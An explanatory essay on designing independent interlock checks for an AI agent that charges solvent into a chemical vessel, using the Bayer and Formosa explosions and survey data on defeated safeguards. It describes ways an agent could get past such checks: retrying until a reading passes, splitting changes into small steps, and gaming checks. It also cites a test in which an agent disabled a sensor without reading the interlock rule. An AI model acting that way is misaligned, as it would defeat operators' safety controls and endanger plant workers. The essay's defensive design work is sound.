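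A real vessel of this kind exploded in August 2008 at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two operators. It used hot solvent to break down waste containing methomyl, an insecticide that gives off heat as it decomposes. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, interlocks should have kept the waste out until the solvent was hot and circulating. But operators had bypassed the temperature interlock and programmers had left the circulation interlock bypassed, so the waste flowed into a cold, nearly empty vessel. A design for the agent's vessel therefore has to cover how people might get around the check as well as how the check works.

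### Conditions, evidence and blocking

The agent's action needs four conditions. For each, the designer chooses the evidence, who or what decides, and what physically stops the solvent.

| Condition | Evidence | Who or what decides | What stops the solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain valve shut | Switch on the valve's stem; flow sensor in the drain line | The vessel's controller | Pump relay and feed valve |
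| Room for the charge plus 50 litres | Level gauge; scales under the vessel's legs | The vessel's controller | Pump relay and feed valve |
| Contents below 60°C | Two thermometers of different types | The vessel's controller | Pump relay and feed valve |
| Nobody servicing the vessel | Position switches on the pump's disconnect and the feed line's hand valve | The technician, who fits the locks | Open disconnect and closed hand valve |

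The relay powers the pump only while the controller keeps sending a permission signal, and the feed valve springs shut without one, so both are fail-safe.

The vessel's working limit is 900 litres. To leave room for the charge and the margin, it must hold no more than 650 litres at the start. A gauge and a set of scales tend to fail for different reasons, such as a stuck float in the gauge or a ladder leaning on the vessel and adding to the weight. The separate float switch at 950 litres stays in place as a trip in case the whole check fails.

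The temperature limit depends on the chemistry. If the solvent is ethanol, which boils at 78°C, a limit of 60°C keeps it well short of boiling. At Bayer the danger was a low temperature, because methomyl built up in the cold tank instead of decomposing as it arrived. The chemicals then began to react, which raised the temperature even though a closed steam valve kept the heater from working. The operator did not realize this. An accurate thermometer can therefore show an acceptable temperature while an unwanted reaction is heating the vessel, so the controller should also block the charge if the vessel is warming with its heater off.

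Bayer's operating procedure did not require anyone to measure the most important variable, the concentration of methomyl in the waste entering the tank. A laboratory result showed too much methomyl in the waste, but the day shift did not tell the night shift. If the contents of the agent's vessel could react with the solvent, the list would need a fifth condition about those contents.

The technician's padlocks keep the pump off even if the controller or the agent has wrong information, and the position switches mainly show the agent why the pump can't start. A recent change made by a person is another useful warning. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts a working air-handling plant through a single command route, where software refuses a command if a person has recently written to the plant.

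The vessel's controller should make the final decision, not the agent's software or a gateway, because a gateway has only a copy of the vessel's state. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) tested where to put the last check on emulated and physical production cells. When the check used a copy, an operator's pause could come too late for the check to detect but before the command ran, making the command unsafe. Only a check in the controller's own cycle prevented this. The tests used software controllers and did not examine whether the arrangement meets safety standards.

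A change that someone has since undone is harder to catch. Suppose a technician locks the pump, swaps a hose and removes the lock while the agent waits for approval. All four conditions are true again, but the agent planned the charge before the hose was changed. D'Agati and colleagues solve this with a version number that increases whenever the relevant state changes. The command carries the version number from when software last checked the command, and the controller refuses the command if the number has since increased.

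### Missing, old and conflicting data

In the pseudocode below, the pump can start only if the readings are complete, fresh, matching and acceptable. The "worse" reading is the one closer to danger, such as the higher of two levels.

```
REQUIRED = drain shut, room in vessel, temperature, nobody servicing

check(litres_still_to_add):
    for each condition in REQUIRED:
        read both sensors
        if either reading is missing:       return BLOCK "no reading"
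        if either reading is over 5 s old:  return BLOCK "old reading"
        if the readings disagree:           return BLOCK "conflict"
        if the worse reading fails:         return BLOCK "not met"
    return ALLOW

when the agent requests a charge:
    if the version number has changed:      refuse
    if the level is not within 20 litres
       of what the agent expects:           refuse
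    if check(200) returns ALLOW:            start pumping
    otherwise:                              refuse and give the reason

every second while pumping:
    if check(litres_still_to_add) does not return ALLOW:
        go to the safe state and wait for a person
```

If the gauge is stuck at 600 litres while the scales indicate 780, the readings conflict and the pump stays off, so the controller does not need to determine which is right.

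The plant's engineers write the list of required conditions, and the agent can't edit it, so the drain check runs even if the agent's request doesn't mention the drain. D'Agati and colleagues use the same arrangement, in which an agent can add conditions to its own request but can't remove the operator's.

The expected level is meant to catch a request for the wrong vessel. If the agent has confused two tags and the neighbouring vessel holds 300 litres, that vessel has enough room that it could pass all four conditions. The mismatch between the expected 600 litres and the actual 300 exposes the mistake. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) makes a similar point about editing files. An instruction to insert text after line 12 runs even if the lines have moved, but an instruction that quotes the surrounding text fails if that text is no longer there.

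Comparing a request with the agent's own reasons can also catch errors. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a prototype for cloud servers in which fixed policies blocked 93% of unsafe requests and consistency checks caught the remaining 7%. The system added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds, which would be negligible for a ten-minute charge.

"No reading" and "not met" both block the pump, but they need different repairs. Someone should check the sensor if the drain position is unknown, and the valve if the drain is open. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* likewise uses checks that can return true, false or unknown. Some software checks let a command through when they can't judge it, to avoid blocking valid work. That may be reasonable for a command that is easy to undo, but 200 litres of solvent is hard to remove from a hot vessel.

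### How old a reading may be

The check requires 50 litres of free volume beyond what the charge needs. If another line is filling the vessel at 20 litres a minute without the agent's knowledge, that margin lasts 150 seconds. Closing the valves takes 10 seconds, so the check can't rely on a reading more than 140 seconds old to prevent an overfill.

Two further allowances shorten the limit. If the level instruments can read 10 litres too low, only 40 litres of the margin are dependable. And once the agent's pump starts, both lines may be running, for a total of 40 litres a minute. The general rule is

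maximum age = (margin − measurement error) / fastest possible inflow − time to stop the flow

With these numbers, the 40 litres last 60 seconds, and the maximum age is 50 seconds. The pseudocode uses a limit of 5 seconds because the instruments report every second. This limit allows for a few lost messages without a false block, and at most about 3 litres can enter unseen. If the instruments' clocks might be wrong by a second, the controller should accept only readings that appear to be at most 4 seconds old.

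The designer has to use the fastest inflow the pipes allow rather than the inflow the agent planned, because the agent didn't know about the second line and left it out of the plan.

Like an approval, the agent's request needs an expiry time. An hour-old request might still pass every check on the vessel but belong to a batch the plant has cancelled.

Some evidence arrives too slowly for this kind of check. Laboratory results at Bayer took more than an hour, which the U.S. Chemical Safety Board judged too slow to keep operators from overcharging the tank. If a condition depends on a laboratory test, the plant has to either hold the vessel unchanged until the result arrives or fit a faster instrument.

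### What independence is worth

Suppose the agent carries out 500 checked actions a day across the plant and gets 2% of them wrong. Without a check, it makes 10 bad actions a day. A check that misses 1% of wrong states lets through one bad action every ten days, if its misses are independent of the agent's errors.

Now suppose that a fifth of the agent's errors also fool the check, perhaps because the agent and the check rely on the same gauge. Two bad actions a day then get through, however well the check works otherwise. It also misses 1% of the other eight, which adds 0.08, for a total of about 2.1 a day. The table shows how many bad actions get through each day as the shared fraction grows.

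| Agent's errors that also fool the check | Check misses 1% of the rest | Check misses 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 2.08 | 2.01 |

When a fifth of the errors are shared, making the check ten times more accurate removes only about 3% of the remaining bad actions. Adding scales that don't depend on the gauge would remove far more of them.

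The shared fraction is hard to measure. Engineers can feed the agent false readings in a test and count how often the check fails too. But even if the agent makes 30 errors and the check catches all of them, the true fraction could still be as high as 10%, because a check that misses 10% of errors would catch all 30 about 4% of the time.

### What false blocks cost

The other 490 actions each day are safe. If the check wrongly blocks 1% of them, it causes about 4.9 needless stops a day. To stay within that rate, each of the four conditions can cause a false block only about once in 400 actions.

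If errors are fully independent, the check also stops 9.9 bad actions a day, so about a third of all blocks are false. If a better model then cuts the agent's error rate from 2% to 0.2%, the check stops about one bad action a day but still causes about five false blocks, so five blocks in six are false. The plant is safer, but the people who deal with the blocks have more reason to think the check is the problem. Engineers should therefore reduce the false-block rate as the agent improves.

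As in the database tests described earlier, a version number that covers too much can cause many false blocks. D'Agati and colleagues estimate the chance of one as

1 − e^(−λΔ)

Here λ is how often the version number changes, and Δ is the time between the two readings. If sensors across the plant change the number 10 times a second and the readings are 0.1 seconds apart, the chance that it changes between them is 63%. If the number changes only when one of the four conditions becomes true or false, perhaps once an hour, the chance falls to about 1 in 36,000. A one-minute wait for approval between the readings would raise it to about 1 in 60.

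### Testing the vessel with a pulse of solvent

A steady level reading may mean that the level in the vessel is steady or that the gauge is stuck. An active test distinguishes the two cases by making a small change and measuring its effect.

The controller can run the pump for one minute, stop it, and compare the result with the 20 litres it should have added. If both the gauge and the scales rise by about 20 litres, the solvent is reaching the right vessel and both instruments are responding. If neither rises, the feed valve may be shut, the drain may be open, or the solvent may be going somewhere else. A rise of 40 litres suggests that another line is open. The 20 litres count towards the charge, so the test adds only a short pause.

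The test must be safe even if the agent's belief is false. Twenty litres fit within the 50-litre margin, so the pulse is a reasonable way to test the level. Using it to test the temperature would be dangerous, because one litre of ethanol makes roughly 500 litres of vapour when it boils, and a 20-litre pulse into a vessel that is too hot could produce 10,000 litres. The controller should therefore use sensors and locks to confirm the temperature, the state of the drain and the absence of technicians before it sends the pulse.

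Bayer's operating procedure warned that heating the tank could start a runaway reaction if it contained more than 1.3% methomyl. It required operators to take a sample before reheating a tank that had cooled below 130°C. An agent that warmed such a tank slightly to test whether heating was safe might start the runaway reaction.

Unlike a measurement, an active test also changes the system each time it is repeated. The checks in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* only read the system's state, so an agent can repeat them freely. But five pulses would add 100 litres of solvent. The controller should allow one pulse per charge and call a person if the result is unclear.

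### After a block

If the check blocks a request with the reason "drain open", for example, the agent can command the drain to close, wait for the stem switch and flow sensor to confirm that it has closed, and submit a new request. It should not keep resending the old request until a reading happens to pass.

Retries can make a good check unreliable. If random noise gives a wrong state a 1% chance of passing on each attempt, the chance that it passes at least once is 18% in 20 attempts and 63% in 100, which software can make in a couple of minutes.

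For the solvent charge, the controller could allow one automatic retry after a missing or old reading, since lost messages are common and harmless. After any other block, it could accept a new request only if the measured state has changed, and after three blocks it could refuse further requests until a person has checked. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* sets a similar limit for robot plans, which are permanently rejected after a fixed number of failed repairs.

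An agent might also get around a limit by splitting one large change into many small ones. The air-handling software in *Narrow and Deep* prevents this by limiting hourly and cumulative changes as well as the size of each step, and by requiring a wait between changes. A limit on the total solvent in each batch would do the same here.

These measures assume an agent that makes mistakes but does not try to defeat the check. *Look Before You Leap* states this assumption and says that an agent that games its checks needs a sandbox, an environment that restricts what its programs can reach. For the vessel, this means removing every route to the pump that bypasses the check.

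### How often people defeat interlocks

People often disable safeguards that get in their way. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, a report by Germany's statutory accident insurers, surveyed 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace safety professionals. On average, they estimated that workers had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, 10% permanently and 17.2% for particular tasks. The average estimate for the chemical industry was 22.4%.

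Respondents most often associated defeated safeguards with troubleshooting (63.3%), which is also when people are least certain about the machine's state. Just over half said a superior in their company had known of a case. DGUV gives an accident rate of 36.8% for companies that tolerate the practice and 17.9% for those that do not.

These figures are estimates by volunteers, whom the insurers recruited partly through trade fairs and social media. They mostly concern guards on machines, not interlocks on chemical vessels. Companies that tolerate defeated safeguards may also be careless in other ways, which would explain some of the difference in accidents. Still, a 2006 report by the HVBG, an earlier federation of accident insurers, also suggested that the problem was common. According to DGUV, the roughly 1,000 experts consulted for that report estimated that safeguards had been defeated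 on 37% or more of stationary industrial machines. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a French summary of the newer survey, attributes about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany to defeated safeguards.

In the survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, but only 14.9% said so of devices such as light barriers, which DGUV says workers generally find less of a hindrance. Designers may therefore prevent more bypasses by removing the reason for them than by forbidding them.

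Bayer's operators had such a reason, because the temperature interlock required 135°C and several of them told investigators that the heater could reach only about 130°C. Some therefore bypassed the interlock at startup and let the heat of the reaction supply the last few degrees. This had worked before, when the tank already contained plenty of hot solvent. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's chairman testified that managers and engineers had long known of the practice (*In House Testimony, CSB Chairman John Bresland Cites Significant Lapses*, 2009). A larger heater or a properly reviewed lower limit would have removed the need for the bypass.

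### Who may bypass the check, and for how long

An operator may need to bypass part of the check, for instance when one of the two thermometers has failed. The operator should first read a separate dial thermometer on the vessel, then use a physical key to bypass the failed sensor. The bypass should cover only that sensor and that charge, and expire after 15 minutes, which is enough for ten minutes of pumping and a short delay. The other thermometer must still be able to block the pump.

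*Preventing False Trips in Legacy Trusted & AADvance Systems*, a case note from the control equipment maker Sensia, describes a system that behaved this way. One transmitter was in bypass when the equipment marked the other as faulty, and the system tripped. The trip was unnecessary because an old setting had triggered the fault signal, but stopping was the correct response when neither transmitter could be relied on.

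Bypassing the whole check is much riskier. If the agent's 500 daily actions are evenly spread, it performs about five every 15 minutes. At a 2% error rate, those five include an average of 0.1 bad actions, as many as get past a working independent check in a whole day.

A time limit on bypassing an interlock fails if operators can use another bypass without one. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' bulletin *A safety device can't protect you if it is bypassed!* (2025) describes a Dutch refinery where a timer ended bypasses of a furnace's low-flow interlock after five minutes. Operators thought five minutes was too short and kept using the old untimed switches, which the company had left beside the equipment. In August 2017, the furnace overheated and caught fire during one of these untimed bypasses. Technical staff later concluded that five minutes had been enough. The company then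 changed its untimed switches to require a supervisor's key.

A log that the agent can't edit should record the operator's name, the reason, the readings at the time, the expiry time and every action taken during the bypass. According to Instrumentation Tools, a trade site, IEC 61511 requires a bypass log, and requires authorization and a visible indication for every bypass. AIChE advises staff to discuss bypasses at shift handover. At Bayer, the night shift did not tell the day shift that it had started filling the tank.

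The log should also show how often people use each bypass. If operators bypass the same thermometer every week, the plant needs to repair it or change the check.

As with a safety instrumented system, the agent must not grant its own bypass, because it may still hold the false belief that led to the block. A human operator bypassed an interlock himself at the Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, in 2004. He was cleaning an empty reactor but went to the wrong one, which was full of hot, reacting vinyl chloride. Its interlock kept the bottom valve shut. According to H2Tools, a safety website, he forced the valve open with an air hose labelled "Emergency Air". The resulting explosion killed five people.

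The interlock correctly reflected the reactor's state, but the operator could override it without checking which reactor he was at. Two months earlier, an operator at the same plant had bypassed a bottom-valve interlock and released vinyl chloride. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Final Report and Safety Video on Formosa Plastics Explosion* says that the company then decided the interlock needed more controls but did not add them quickly enough.

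Agents can also act on a safeguard without reading the rules that govern it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) describes a smart-home test in which an agent had permission to disable a faulty air sensor. It disabled the sensor and closed the maintenance request without reading the interlock rule, as the task required. Permission to work on a device doesn't show that the conditions for the work are met, so the controller has to check those conditions itself.

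### When stopping is not the safe state

Stopping the pump is usually safe for this vessel, but if a full shutdown also stops the stirrer and cooling water, a hot spot can develop and the temperature can keep rising. The fire at the Dutch refinery began when the flow of liquid through the furnace stopped but the burners kept firing.

The designer should therefore specify what each part does when the check fails during a charge:

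| Problem | Pump and feed valve | Heater | Stirrer | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level too high or drain open | Stop and close | Off | On | On |
| Temperature too high | Stop and close | Off | On | Full |
| Reading missing or in conflict | Stop and close | Off | On | On |
| Technician needs to reach inside | Stop and close | Off | Off and locked | On, if it poses no danger |

This table would be wrong for a vessel in which the solvent controls a reaction. At Bayer, the hot solvent diluted the methomyl and absorbed its heat. If a reactive chemical and a solvent enter together, cutting off only the solvent makes the mixture more concentrated. The controller should close the reactive feed first and keep adding solvent while the vessel has room. Closing valves can also create a hazard, because solvent trapped between two closed valves expands as it warms and can burst the pipe.

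The check must also never delay a command that makes the vessel safer. The agent, an operator or another program should be able to stop the pump or turn on full cooling even when every sensor has failed. Restarting the pump requires all four conditions.

An interrupted charge leaves the vessel partly filled, so the agent's plan no longer matches what is in the vessel. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that engineers approve in advance how a robot should leave each action if it loses permission to continue, then withdraw permission at random points and compare the result with what they approved. For the vessel, they could use water instead of solvent and interrupt the charge during the pulse, halfway through the charge, and just before it ends. Each time, they would measure how long the flow takes to stop, because the maximum age of a reading depends on that time. If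 the valves take 30 seconds to close instead of 10, that maximum falls from 50 seconds to 30.
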